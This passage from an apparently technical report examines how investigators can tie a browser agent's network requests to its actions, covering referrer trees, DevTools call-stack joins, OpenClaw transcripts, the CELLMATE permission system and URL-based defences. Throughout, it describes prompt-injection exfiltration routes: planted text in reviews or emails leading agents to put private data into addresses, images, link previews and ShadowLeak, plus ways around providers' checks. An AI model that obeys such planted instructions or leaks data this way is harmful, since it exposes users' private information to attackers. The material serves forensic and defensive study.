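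A company can read encrypted traffic on its own network by using a proxy that decrypts it and encrypts it again. A website's operator can also log the full requests that reach its server. Either log could include the Fetch Metadata headers, which didn't exist when researchers developed these methods. A Sec-Fetch-Dest value of "document" identifies a page opened in a tab more directly than a count of children does. An investigator with these headers may not need a classifier to find page requests, but would still have to work out which script requests followed from clicks.

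### Shortened referrers

Even in a decrypted log, referrers now contain less information. By default, current browsers send a page's full address only with requests to the same origin. Requests to other origins include only the page's origin, and sites can choose to send even less. In the kettle example, the advertising company would receive "https://shop.example/" as the referrer for its pixel, R3, instead of the address of the kettle page.

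This breaks the session algorithm, because no earlier request in the log is for "https://shop.example/". The algorithm would follow its third rule and start a new session with the shop's home page as the root, so the log would seem to show a visit to a page that the agent never opened. If the agent had opened the home page earlier, the algorithm would attach the pixel to that visit instead. R1 would also lose one of its four children, which weakens the classifier's most informative feature. The loss would be greater on pages that load most of their files from other companies.

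Referrers were unreliable even before browsers shortened them. Vassio and colleagues found that 10% to 15% of requests from PC browsers had no referrer. The share was close to 60% for one Samsung tablet browser in 2013 and rose further, so they excluded that browser from their analysis.

### Single-page applications and prefetching

Many sites are now *single-page applications*, which load one HTML document and then use scripts to change what it displays. A user can open, read and delete a message without the browser requesting a new page. According to the abstract of *Reconstructing Interactions with Rich Internet Applications from HTTP Traces*, which describes a forensic tool called ForenRIA, traffic from such sites consists mostly of application data, with no obvious clues to what the user did. A classifier that looks for HTML files with many children would find little besides the first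 page load.

*Recovering user-interactions of Rich Internet Applications through replaying of HTTP traces* (2018) proposes running the application again from the recorded traffic to work out which user actions could have produced it. Replay seems more promising for agents than either older method because it can connect a script request with a button. But it needs the recorded responses as well as the requests, and it depends on the site's code behaving the same way again. Like a call stack, replay can't show whether a click or a scroll caused a request if both produce the same one.

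Prefetching can also make a classifier record a click at the wrong time. A prefetched page may have no children at first, so the classifier would probably label it automatic. If the agent later clicks the link, the browser will request the page's images and scripts with that page as the referrer. The classifier would then probably count the prefetch as an action, but with the time of the prefetch instead of the click. An investigator who matched it to the agent's tool calls by time could choose the wrong call.

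### Tests on agent traffic

No published test appears to measure how well referrer trees or user-action classifiers separate the requests triggered by an agent's actions from automatic ones. The script in the 2016 experiment is the closest substitute, but it clicked at random, with pauses modelled on a person's.

The main features differ between agents and people. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) reports a median gap between requests of about 3.2 seconds for agents and 0.6 seconds for people, so a time limit chosen for people may not suit agents. The number of children can also be misleading. According to *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026), documentation sites typically receive only one or two requests per session from coding agents, which take the text they need in a single fetch. Such a request has few or no children, so a classifier trained on people would probably call it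 automatic even though the agent chose to make it.

Other researchers have tried to identify broader activities from agents' encrypted traffic. In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) had a language model browse ten real websites in the style of 15 invented people. From blocks of 1,000 packets, their software recognised the site about 93% of the time and the browsing style about 84%. They used fixed blocks because single-page designs and endless scrolling make it unrealistic, in their view, to find where one page ends and the next begins. These results therefore don't imply that a single click could be identified.

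Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, come closer to identifying individual actions. They recorded 3,114 runs of agents doing tasks such as answering questions and writing code, and divided the traffic into steps such as "search" or "fetch a page". They then tested eight existing methods for assigning each step to one of 47 groups. The methods were right between 35.5% and 46.2% of the time, which is far better than chance. However, Li and colleagues used the agents' own session logs to find where each step began, and an investigator with only traffic would not have those logs. They also hid the servers' addresses, which an investigator could normally see and use.

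Accuracy was also misleading in the same study's test of recognising malicious tasks. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious, so calling every run harmless would have scored 90.4%. One method got exactly that score and caught only 15% of the malicious runs. Four methods caught nearly all attacks on websites but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape its sandbox, because that traffic looked like ordinary programming.

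### Malware detection from missing user input

Some security tools look for requests that no user input explains. *User Intention-Based Traffic Dependence Analysis for Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Banick and colleagues, 2012) describes one called CR-Miner, built to catch spyware that sends data from a person's computer. It runs on that computer, so it can record clicks and key presses as well as traffic.

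CR-Miner also builds trees, each with a user's input as its root. The first request after a click belongs to that click if it comes from the same program and matches the link's address. A later request belongs to an earlier one if it comes from the same program within about 15 seconds and its referrer has the same domain. Another rule links requests that share a referrer, so late requests can still be added to a tree. Zhang and colleagues call any request that fits in no tree a "vagabond" and treat it as suspicious, apart from known automatic traffic such as software updates. They report an average accuracy of 99.6% for 20 users. Because CR-Miner compares only domains, shortened referrers wouldn't break its main rule, but it may confuse two pages on the same site.

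The method assumes that legitimate browsing begins with a person's input and that malicious software hasn't forged that input. Neither assumption holds well for an agent, because the agent's software supplies the clicks, as *FP-Agent* (2026) describes. An ordinary session may therefore contain no human input after the first request for help.

As with vWitness, a developer would therefore have to choose which inputs CR-Miner accepts. If it accepted only physical keyboard and mouse input, it would treat R1, R5 and R6 as suspicious. If it also accepted the agent's tool calls, all three would pass. It would still flag spyware that sent requests on its own, but it would miss requests an agent sent because it was following a stranger's instructions.

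## How can a request be tied to one action of an agent?

An agent's software can log every command it gives the browser, along with the time. An investigator can then match this log against the browser's request log to look for the tool call that caused each request. Nobody has such a log for a person, so the methods for ordinary traffic have to infer clicks from their effects.

No published source appears to describe every step of matching a request to one agent action. The procedure below combines fields and tools that browser makers and researchers document separately, and nobody seems to have measured how often it is right.

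### Recording the agent's actions

The action log should give each tool call's start and end times, the tab it acted on, and its target, which is either an address or a page element. Playwright can record most of this. According to Playwright's *Tracing*, its tool server for agents writes an action log and a network log as separate files. In its example, an agent testing a shop's checkout calls browser_navigate with the cart page's address and browser_click with the target "e15". The trace also includes page snapshots, which an investigator would need to find out what "e15" was.

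One tool call can combine several actions, such as clicks. In a task timed in *Building Browser Agents* (2025), an agent performed 43 actions in 23 tool calls. Matching a request to a call that combined several actions would not show which action caused the request.

A separate record of input events can fill this gap. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) describes LiteAgent, a testing tool that connects to the agent's browser through the DevTools Protocol and adds a script that logs every click, scroll and keystroke, with the time between them. But the script runs inside the page, so a hostile page might be able to interfere with it.

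### Recording the requests

Chrome's DevTools Protocol reports each request in an event named requestWillBeSent. Chromium's definition of the protocol gives the event these fields, among others:

| Field | Content | Use in the join |
|---|---|---|
| requestId | An identifier that stays the same through redirects | Groups the steps of a redirect chain |
| loaderId | An identifier for the page load, empty for requests from workers | Links a file to the document that needed it |
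| frameId | An identifier for the page or embedded frame | Separates the shop's requests from those of an embedded advertisement |
| timestamp, wallTime | The time on the browser's internal clock and in UTC | Allows comparison with the action log |
| initiator | What issued the request, with a call stack for scripts | Gives the first link of the chain |
| hasUserGesture | Whether a user gesture initiated the request | Offers a supporting clue |

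None of the event's fields identifies the tab, so the recorder has to note which tab each event came from. If the agent's software runs on a different computer from the browser, the recorder must also correct for any difference between their clocks.

The hasUserGesture field may not be enough to replace the join, even though the protocol doesn't restrict the field to navigations. Chromium's definition doesn't specify how the browser sets it. If it depends on recent input, as user activation does, it could also be true for an automatic request that follows a click.

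### Following the chain

With both records available, an investigator can work backwards from each request:

1. Read the initiator. If its type is "parser", the loader identifier shows which page load the request belongs to. If the type is "script", start from the call stack.
2. If the stack begins in delayed code, such as a timer's, go to the stack that came before it. Deno's *Runtime.StackTrace*, a reference page for developers, describes a "parent" field that holds this earlier stack. Repeat until the chain reaches an input event or a page load.
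3. Match an input event to a tool call. A click at time *i* matches a call that ran from *s* to *e* if *s* ≤ *i* ≤ *e* and both have the same tab and target. If the request is itself a navigation to an address the agent opened, compare the tab, time and address instead.
4. Label the request. It is action-triggered if it fetched the document that a tool call opened, or if its chain leads to a matched click. It is automatic if the chain leads to a page load or to code that the page ran by itself. If the chain breaks off, or leads to input that no tool call explains, the request is undetermined.

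The next table applies these steps to the kettle log, assuming the recorder saved complete call stacks. It omits R8 because the chat window sent that request, not a page in one of the agent's tabs.

| Row | Chain | Matching tool call | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: kettle page | None (initiator "other") | Open shop.example/kettle | Action-triggered |
| R2: style sheet | HTML of the kettle page | None | Automatic |
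| R3: advertising pixel | Script that ran as the page loaded | None | Automatic |
| R4: "product viewed" report | Script that ran as the page loaded | None | Automatic |
| R5: further reviews | loadReviews, then a click on "more reviews" | Click "more reviews" | Action-triggered |
| R6: helper.example | None (initiator "other") | Open helper.example | Action-triggered |
| R7: logo | HTML of helper.example | None | Automatic |

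The join separates R5 from R4, which neither the headers nor the referrer trees could do. It still gives R1 and R6 the same label, because the agent opened both addresses.

A careful recorder would save the label of each automatic request along with the identifier of the tool call that led to it. For example, R2 is automatic, but it belongs to the page load that the agent's first tool call started. With these identifiers, an investigator could list all the requests that followed from one action.

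### Matching by time alone

A simpler method matches requests to actions by time alone. Playwright's *Trace viewer* describes a program in which a developer can double-click an action to see only the network requests made during it. This is useful for debugging a website, but it can go wrong in two ways as a method of attribution.

Suppose the kettle page checks the stock level every five seconds. The agent's tool call for "more reviews" runs from 12.0 to 12.4 seconds, with the click at 12.1. The page sends a stock check at 12.2 and requests the reviews at 12.6, after a short delay in its code. The viewer would show the stock check under the click and leave out the request for reviews. A longer window would include that request, but also more of the page's automatic requests.

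Following the chain avoids both errors, since only the click has to fall within the tool call. The request can come later.

### Timers and polling

To keep the chain across a timer, the recorder must first set a permitted depth for earlier stacks. A test in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, sets this depth to ten, starts a timer and checks that the debugger captures the earlier stack. The test's description says that the depth must be greater than zero for the capture to work. A chain with more delayed steps than the setting allows would presumably lose its beginning. The recorder must also turn on the protocol's debugger, or script requests will have no call stack at all.

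When an action starts a repeating timer, it seems best to label the first request as action-triggered and the rest as automatic, while linking all of them to the action. For example, an agent might click "notify me of new reviews", after which the page checks the server for new reviews every 30 seconds for an hour. All 120 requests trace back to the click, but it would be wrong to count them as 120 actions.

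Polling that starts when the page loads can cause a more serious error, in which the join labels a request automatic although the agent wrote its contents. For example, many sites save a draft every few seconds. If an agent types a comment into such a page, the next save sends the comment to the server, but the chain for that request leads back to the page load. To find out what the agent disclosed, an investigator therefore has to compare the contents of automatic requests with what the agent typed.

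The last step, matching a call stack to a particular click, is also unreliable because the stack identifies only functions. If the agent clicks "more reviews" twice within a second, the two stacks may be identical, and only the timing can suggest which click led to which request.

Browser developers are working on a mechanism that could in principle show which click a request came from. WICG's *Soft Navigations*, a draft from a group that develops proposals for web standards, relies on the browser tracking which task started which. According to an explanatory text for the draft, the browser gives each interaction, such as a click, its own context and carries that context through delayed operations such as fetch() and setTimeout. It can then connect a later change on the screen with the original click. The draft's aim is to measure page speed.

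The proposal also addresses a gap in the navigation record. Chrome for Developers' *Final Soft Navigations origin trial starting in Chrome 147* explains that when a single-page application moves to a new view, the navigation is visible to the site's own code but not to the browser. Until browsers detect these view changes, an investigator has to treat them like any other click that runs a script.

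### Redirects, workers and shared browsers

When a server redirects a request, the protocol keeps the same request identifier and reports each new step with the response that caused it. A recorder that saves one entry per identifier can overwrite the address the agent opened with the final address, and the match with the tool call will then fail. Keeping every step and matching the tool call to the first one avoids this.

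A page can also redirect with a script, which makes the browser start a new navigation. If helper.example did this, the new page's chain would lead to code at helper.example, so the join would label the request automatic even though the agent's visit caused it.

Requests from a worker have an empty loader identifier, so nothing ties them to a page load. They are undetermined unless the worker's call stack helps identify their cause. WebSocket messages are even harder to attribute. Chromium's protocol can record an initiator when a page opens the connection, but the events for individual messages contain only an identifier, a time and the message itself. If an agent clicks "send" in a chat that uses a WebSocket, the investigator has to match the message to the click by time and content.

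A person may use the browser while the agent is working. Both produce trusted clicks, so the page's event record can't distinguish them. A click that matches no tool call probably came from the person, though the agent's log may be incomplete. If the person clicks the same element during the agent's tool call, the join will attribute that click to the agent. Giving the agent its own browser session would prevent most of these mistakes.

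Measuring how much these failures matter in practice will probably require a benchmark built for the purpose. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and why. None of the benchmarks they catalogued evaluates the complete chain of records, and few systems are reported to protect their records from later alteration. They also caution that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, so even a complete account of the steps would not establish whether the agent had good grounds for its action.

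### What investigators recovered from OpenClaw

The join works only if someone has set up the recording in advance. After a real incident, investigators may have only the files that the agent's software happened to save. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied those files for OpenClaw in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. It takes instructions through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can send email, run commands and control a web browser. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a virtual machine, had it carry out a series of actions and compared copies of the disk taken before and after each one.

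OpenClaw's session transcripts were the richest source of information. For each tool call, a transcript gives the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. The result repeats the identifier and adds a time and an error flag, so investigators can build a timeline of what the agent did. A separate log records when each call started and ended, but OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours. If a call appears in this log but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript.

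These files provide only the agent's records, which still have to be matched with records of network traffic. Gruber and Hilgert left network traffic out of their study, so they don't show which requests followed from a tool call.

OpenClaw can also act on a schedule. It keeps a history of each scheduled job, which lets investigators identify activity that did not immediately follow a user request. Depending on the job's settings, the actions appear either in the main transcript or in a separate file, so investigators may need to check both.

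Someone may have given an instruction even when the request is missing. The user may have asked for a daily price check weeks earlier, or the agent may have created the job after reading a planted instruction. An investigator would have to find the tool call that set up the job and work out what prompted that call. This can be difficult because OpenClaw doesn't always handle the same request in the same way. When asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of tasks that it reviews periodically.

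A subagent's transcript can also mislead readers about who gave an instruction. OpenClaw's main agent can start a subagent to handle part of a task, and writes the prompt for it. The subagent's transcript stores this prompt under the role "user", the same label that the main transcript uses for messages from a person. A search of all the transcripts for user instructions would therefore return some that no person gave. If the main agent had copied text planted by a stranger into the prompt, that text would also appear to come from the user.

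Investigators can correct this by finding the tool call that started the subagent. That call records the prompt and the new session's identifier. OpenClaw also keeps a list of subagent runs, but by default it removes each entry within about an hour of creation. The subagent's transcript often stays on disk longer.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting an agent's actions into four groups: those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it took on its own initiative, and those whose origin investigators can't determine. In the kettle example, R1 belongs in the first group and R5 arguably in the second. R6 doesn't fit well in any group, because the user didn't ask for it and the agent didn't make it on its own initiative. For work on prompt injection, the scheme needs a fifth group for instructions from third parties.

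Gruber and Hilgert propose tracing each action back through the transcript, including any reasoning the model's provider released. They acknowledge that this reasoning is often a summary and may leave out what influenced the model. OpenClaw also doesn't save the exact text the model received before each decision. An investigator can see that the agent read the kettle reviews and then opened helper.example, but would need a different kind of evidence to test whether reading the reviews caused it to open the site.

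### CELLMATE: permission without attribution

A security system can block an agent's request without knowing why the agent sent it. CELLMATE, a system by Meng and colleagues, checks every HTTP request from the agent's browser session, whether automatic or triggered by an action, against a policy based on the user's task.

Meng and colleagues considered several places to intercept requests. A firewall or proxy outside the browser can block traffic reliably but may also affect other programs. A modified browser would give the strongest control, but someone would have to maintain it. They chose a Chrome extension because people can install it easily and use it with any agent, but they have to assume that no other extension is interfering with the requests.

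An address alone may not show what a request does, so CELLMATE relies on an *agent sitemap*, a list that a website's developers would publish. Each entry matches a type of request to a named action. In the Amazon example, a POST request to a certain checkout address is named "PlaceOrder". An entry can also specify details to check, such as the order total. Amazon's order request doesn't include the total, so CELLMATE's extension reads it from the checkout page and keeps it after the page closes.

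Meng and colleagues wrote a sitemap by hand for 51 operations on GitLab, using the list of routes in GitLab's source code. Most sites don't have such a file yet. Meng and colleagues expect developers to write sitemaps as they already write other security settings, but the paper doesn't show that developers will do so. Where a sitemap is incomplete, users are no better protected than without CELLMATE.

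The join can show that a click caused a POST request, and a sitemap could show that the request placed an order.

#### Choosing a policy

Website developers or other trusted parties write policies in advance. When the user enters a task, a language model predicts which websites the agent will need, then picks the smallest set of policies that would allow the task on each site. If the user asks the agent to look at their Amazon cart and buy the contents only if they cost less than 50 dollars, the model should pick one policy for viewing the cart and another that allows purchases up to 50 dollars. The user can review and change the selection before the agent starts.

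The model receives only the user's prompt and the policy descriptions, not web pages, so an instruction planted in a page can't cause it to grant more access. If the prompt is vague, the model grants no access. Meng and colleagues give the example of "purchase a coffee maker", which doesn't name a shop.

A policy can also limit how often an agent makes a certain kind of request. Without a limit, an agent allowed to spend up to $50 could place two $49 orders. CELLMATE can count matching requests and block the second order. It also slows down rapid actions so that one finishes before the next begins, which keeps the values it checks up to date. This spacing would also make the join more reliable, because requests from different actions would overlap less.

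Each policy also lists outside domains that the site's developers trust, such as Amazon's image servers. CELLMATE therefore doesn't need to work out whether a click caused an image request. But the entries cover whole domains, so it would apparently allow any request to them, whatever data the URL contained.

#### Results

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 tasks with three models from 2025. The first three rows of the table show how often each model chose exactly the right policies. The last row covers the retail tasks in which the model also had to extract values such as a price limit.

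| Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (149) | 96.6% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Travel (36) | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Version control (24) | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Retail, with values (32) | 84.4% | 81.3% | 96.9% |

The figure of over 94% covers only the choice of policies. Two of the models had more trouble getting the values right as well. A wrong spending limit could matter as much as a wrong policy. A common mistake was to leave out a value that the prompt only implied, such as the quantity when adding one item to a cart.

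Some errors in choosing policies are more dangerous than others. In one case, a model left out permission to rename a list, which would only have stopped the agent from finishing. In another, it confused a wishlist with a shopping cart and granted permission to add items to the cart. Models also sometimes granted more permissions than the task required. The user's review might catch such mistakes, but the tests didn't measure how carefully people read the list of permissions.

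In the GitLab trial, the policies allowed the agent only to read and write issues. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attack scripts, which attempted actions such as deleting a project, creating an access token or adding an attacker's SSH key. Because scripts carried out the attacks, the result doesn't depend on how well a model resists injections.

CELLMATE also slowed browsing somewhat. A sequence of 11 page navigations on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it. The time rose by 7.25%, to 14.94 seconds, with 100 sitemap entries and by 15%, to 16.02 seconds, with 300. Meng and colleagues argue that users would hardly notice, because agents spend most of their time waiting for the language model.

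#### Limits

CELLMATE can't stop an agent from misusing an action the policy allows, such as posting a comment. The WASP benchmark includes such attacks on Reddit, mostly aimed at phishing or harassment, but Meng and colleagues left them out of their case study. CELLMATE also doesn't check WebSocket messages, so an action a site sends this way would bypass the policy.

In the kettle example, the user named only shop.example, so CELLMATE would refuse R6, the visit to helper.example. It would do so without tracking whether the stranger's review had influenced the agent. If the user had also asked for a price comparison with helper.example, and the policy allowed the agent to open pages there, R6 would go through with the order number in its address.

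The same rule would make CELLMATE block harmless requests that the policy's writer hadn't anticipated. For example, an agent might follow a link to the manufacturer's website to check a claim in a review. An investigator therefore couldn't assume that every refused request came from an injection.

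## Can an automatic request carry out an injected instruction?

An automatic request can carry out an injected instruction if the agent writes an address containing private data and a program then loads that address automatically. In the kettle example, R8, the image in the agent's answer, leaked the order number this way.

### How an address carries data

A web address often contains more than the location of a page. When somebody searches a shop for "kettle", the search term usually appears in the address of the results page, so the shop's server receives it with the request. Servers commonly log requested addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this. If planted text gets a model to request a web address that contains the user's email address, the attacker can read the email address in the server's log, even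 if the server doesn't return a page.

The data can stay there for a long time. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a tool that lets Claude models read web pages, warns that website publishers may keep any data in a URL, even for customers whose data Anthropic doesn't retain.

An obvious check is to search the log for the private data. In the kettle example, a search for the order number would find R8 and R6 (the visit to helper.example). It would probably also find R7 (the logo on helper.example), because its referrer would be R6's address. R7 gave helper.example nothing new, since R6 had already delivered the number.

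A search can also miss a leak. In ShadowLeak, an attack described below, the agent encoded the data before sending it, so a search for the victim's name would have found nothing.

### The image in the agent's answer

The agent made no tool call for R8, and the recorder described in the previous section would miss the request because it covers only the agent's own tabs. The chat window may be a separate tab, a phone app or a desktop program, and R8 appears only in the traffic of whichever displayed the answer. The eight-row example log combines the two sources, but a real investigator would have to find and combine them.

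R8 is easy to overlook even in the chat window's traffic. If the chat runs in a web page and a script adds the image, the browser should label the request as a cross-site image load with no Sec-Fetch-User header and "script" as its initiator. R3, the shop's advertising pixel, has the same values.

To trace R8, an investigator can search the agent's saved answers for the address that the chat window requested. A match shows which answer contained the image, and the transcript shows what the agent had read before writing that answer. The chat window may load the image again whenever the user reopens the conversation, so a second request doesn't mean the agent did anything more.

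Whether an answer leaks data can also depend on the app in which the user reads it. According to the Embrace The Red security blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the blogger reported this kind of leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. That May, Microsoft used a browser security header to stop Bing Chat from loading images in general. OpenAI added a check on addresses in December 2023, but the blogger found ways around it, and the company's macOS and iOS apps lacked the check.

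### Link previews and log viewers

Many messaging apps show a preview of a linked page, with its title, a description and a small picture, which requires a request for the page. The security company PromptArmor points out in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* that this is the same type of network request as a click on the link. If an agent's answer contains a link to an attacker's server with private data in the address, the preview request can send the data to the attacker as soon as the message arrives, whereas without previews the user would normally have to click first. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, had already warned of the same problem in Slack.

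PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was exposed to the leak when people used it through Telegram with the default settings. The company also set up a test site that records preview requests and the data in them, and lets users report which agent and app they tried. The tests show that the leak happens in practice, but not how common it is, because volunteers choose what to test and report.

Both the agent's developer and the messaging app can prevent these requests. OpenClaw has a setting that turns off previews in Telegram, and Slack lets a program turn them off for the messages it posts.

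The messaging company's own software often makes the preview request. PromptArmor's site, for example, has recorded requests from Slack's and Telegram's preview programs. This kind of request may be missing from both the agent's browser log and the traffic of the user's device. The attacker's server would record a visit by the preview program, and that record would look the same whether the agent or a person posted the link. A visit in the server's log therefore doesn't prove that the user clicked.

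A request can also happen long after the agent has finished. PromptArmor describes a leak through the OpenAI page where developers review logged responses from their applications. The page loaded images in those responses even if the developer's own application had blocked them, so opening a flagged response could send private data to the attacker.

In that case, the request traces back to the reviewer, whose click on the log entry loaded the image, even though the instruction came from the attacker. Investigators should therefore read saved answers as plain text, or on a machine that can't load outside images, because loading an image may complete the leak they are investigating.

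### ShadowLeak

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that the security firm reported to OpenAI in June 2025. The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that writes reports using material from the web and connected accounts. Radware sent an email with instructions that a person might never notice, because an attacker can make such text tiny or the same colour as the background. When the user asked Deep Research to review the day's emails, the agent read the instructions, took personal details from another message and opened a web address on Radware's server with those details included in the address.

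Radware and the press called this a "zero-click" attack, meaning the user clicked nothing. The request was still action-triggered under the definitions used here, because the agent opened the address with a tool call. The request resembles R6 more than R8.

The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company's web proxy and the security software on its computers could not record it. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* quotes the researchers as saying that the attack leaves no network-level evidence and is nearly impossible for a business customer to detect. OpenAI may have had records, and the attacker's server would have received the request, but the customer had access to neither.

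Radware also observed that ChatGPT restricted which image addresses it would load in an answer, but found no comparable restriction on the addresses Deep Research could open. In this respect, OpenAI protected users better against automatic requests than against the agent's own navigations.

Radware reports that the final version of its attack succeeded every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many it ran. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes what appears to be the same email and says it worked 50% of the time. The figures may describe different versions, since Radware tried several and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report.

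OpenAI fixed the problem by early August 2025 and marked it as resolved on 3 September. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen anyone use the attack outside its research. This is weak reassurance, because victims would have had no network evidence to report.

The next table compares the four routes.

| Route | Event that causes the request | Usual sender | Who may have a record, besides the receiving server |
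|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer (R8) | The chat window displays the answer | The user's browser or app | The user or their employer |
| Link preview | The agent's message arrives | The messaging company's servers | The messaging company |
| Image in a log viewer | A reviewer opens the response | The reviewer's browser | The reviewer's employer |
| Provider's browsing tool (ShadowLeak) | The agent's tool call | The AI provider's servers | The AI provider |

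### OpenAI's rule for public addresses

OpenAI's 2026 post on links explains when its agents may load an address without asking the user. The company calls this loading "automatically", a broader use of the word than in this report, since it covers R6, which the agent chose to open, as well as R8.

The check works as follows:

1. A crawler scans public web pages and records their addresses in an index. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
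2. Before the agent loads an address, OpenAI's software checks whether the index contains that exact address.
3. If it does, the agent can load the address without asking.
4. If it doesn't, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user. The warning states that the link isn't verified and may include information from the conversation.

The reasoning is that an address already public, independently of any conversation, is unlikely to contain the user's private data. OpenAI considered relying on a list of trusted sites but objects that a trusted site may redirect the browser to an untrusted one, and that a strict list would produce so many false alarms that people might learn to click through them without thinking.

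In the kettle example, the agent could open the kettle page if the index contained it. Embrace The Red adds that ChatGPT seems to treat any address the user enters as safe for that session, so R1 should pass either way. The addresses in R6 and R8 contain the user's order number, so the index probably doesn't contain them. OpenAI's software would then stop both requests without needing to determine which was action-triggered. If the check ran before the DNS lookup, it should also stop requests to the made-up Wikipedia subdomains that Trail of Bits used to leak data.

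In its post on prompt injection, OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url and says it applied to navigations and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, which it has since discontinued, and to searches and navigations in Deep Research. OpenAI doesn't claim to check every file that a page requests while loading. Extending Safe Url to all these requests would probably break many sites, because scripts often build addresses that no crawler has seen.

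The rule also leaves some leaks possible, because the choice between public addresses can itself reveal information. Embrace The Red says OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its technical paper. If an attacker can see visits to *n* addresses in the index, the choice of one can reveal at most log₂ *n* bits, or three bits for eight addresses. No private data would appear in any address, and the requests would look like ordinary browsing.

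#### What a warning or a blocked request shows

OpenAI describes Safe Url as a way to detect when information from a conversation would reach a third party, but the published test is whether an address is already public. A warning therefore shows that the address wasn't in the index of public addresses. This doesn't prove an injection, because the index could also lack a page published that morning or a private link to a shared document. Planted text may also have told the agent to open an address that passes the test. OpenAI says the rule doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

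If the software blocks an address, no request goes out and the traffic log has no entry. Only OpenAI's records could show that the agent tried to open it. The agent may then open a different page because the software prompted it to find another way. An investigator who saw only this later request might look for its cause in the user's task or in page content, when the immediate cause was the block.

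*The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of how planted text gets agents to disclose secrets, shows how hard it is for outsiders to interpret a missing request. ChatGPT never leaked the secret in 48 valid trials, but the model leaked it in up to 100% of trials when the researchers used it through OpenAI's developer interface. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model in ChatGPT ignored the planted text or whether it obeyed and another part of the product stopped it. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, but outsiders can't check this. Even if the true leak rate were about 6%, 48 independent trials would show no leaks about one time in twenty.

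OpenAI has also introduced a stricter option called Lockdown Mode. According to Willison (2026), it limits outbound requests to block the last stage of a leak, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an injection.

### Anthropic's rule for web_fetch

According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's web_fetch tool lets Claude open only the exact addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned. If Claude follows an injected instruction to add private data to an address and open the result, the tool blocks the request because neither the user nor the search tool supplied that address.

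In July 2026 Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a gap through which a hostile website could obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally and didn't pay a reward. It closed the gap by stopping its web fetch tool from following links inside pages it had fetched. Before this change, Anthropic's documentation page *Web fetch tool* listed such links among the permitted addresses and warned that some risk of leaks remained.

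OpenAI's test depends on whether an address is public, while Anthropic's depends on where in the conversation it appeared. Anthropic's test is more useful for attributing instructions, because an investigator can look for the message or search result that first contained the address. But finding it in a user message doesn't prove that the user supplied it, because developers often put untrusted text into the same message as the user's request (Willison, 2025). The documentation also permits addresses returned by tools that run on the developer's side. The label "user" can therefore be misleading, as it was in OpenClaw's subagent transcripts.

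If the shop built its own assistant on Claude and pasted the reviews into the user message, any complete address in a stranger's review would count as one the user had provided. The tool would still reject R6, because the stranger didn't know the order number and couldn't have written the full address. R8 would be unaffected, because the chat window loads that image without using web_fetch.

As with ShadowLeak, the request leaves from the provider's servers, but Anthropic gives developers who use web_fetch a record of each fetch, with an identifier, the address and the time of retrieval. The tool sometimes returns a saved copy, so a fetch in this record may have no matching entry in the website's log.

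### What a user's confirmation proves

If ChatGPT warns the user about R6 and the user opens the link anyway, the user's click causes the request. That makes R6 user-initiated in the narrowest sense, even though the agent put the address together on a stranger's instructions.

The browser's records could make the request look even more like the user's own idea. OpenAI's warning also offers to copy the link. If the user pastes it into the address bar, the resulting navigation has the Sec-Fetch-Site value "none", as it would if they had thought of the address themselves.

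A recorded confirmation is good evidence that the user approved the address as displayed, but not that they understood what it contained, because an order number looks normal in a shop's links and an encoded name looks like random characters. OpenAI says that Safe Url can show the user the information that would be sent, which should help more than showing the address alone. Even then, the user may assume that the agent needs the page for the task. If the address redirects, the user may have approved only the first address.

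People also approve requests without much attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each session included one permission request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

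These results concern programming commands, and people may pay more attention to a rare warning about a link. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had few consequences for them. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check. However, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests that people examine some kinds of request.

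The figures still give a rough idea of how strongly an approval suggests that the user wanted the action. If users approve 97% of the actions they want and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones they don't want, an approval is only about 1.12 times (0.97 / 0.864) as likely for a wanted action as for a dangerous, unwanted one. An investigator who started with even odds that the user wanted the action would raise the probability to about 53% after learning of the approval.

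A refusal would be much stronger evidence. On the same assumptions, a refusal is about 4.5 times as likely for an unwanted action as for a wanted one, so it would raise the probability that the user didn't want the action from 50% to about 82%. Refused requests never reach the network, so the agent's software has to record them, ideally with the exact text the user saw.

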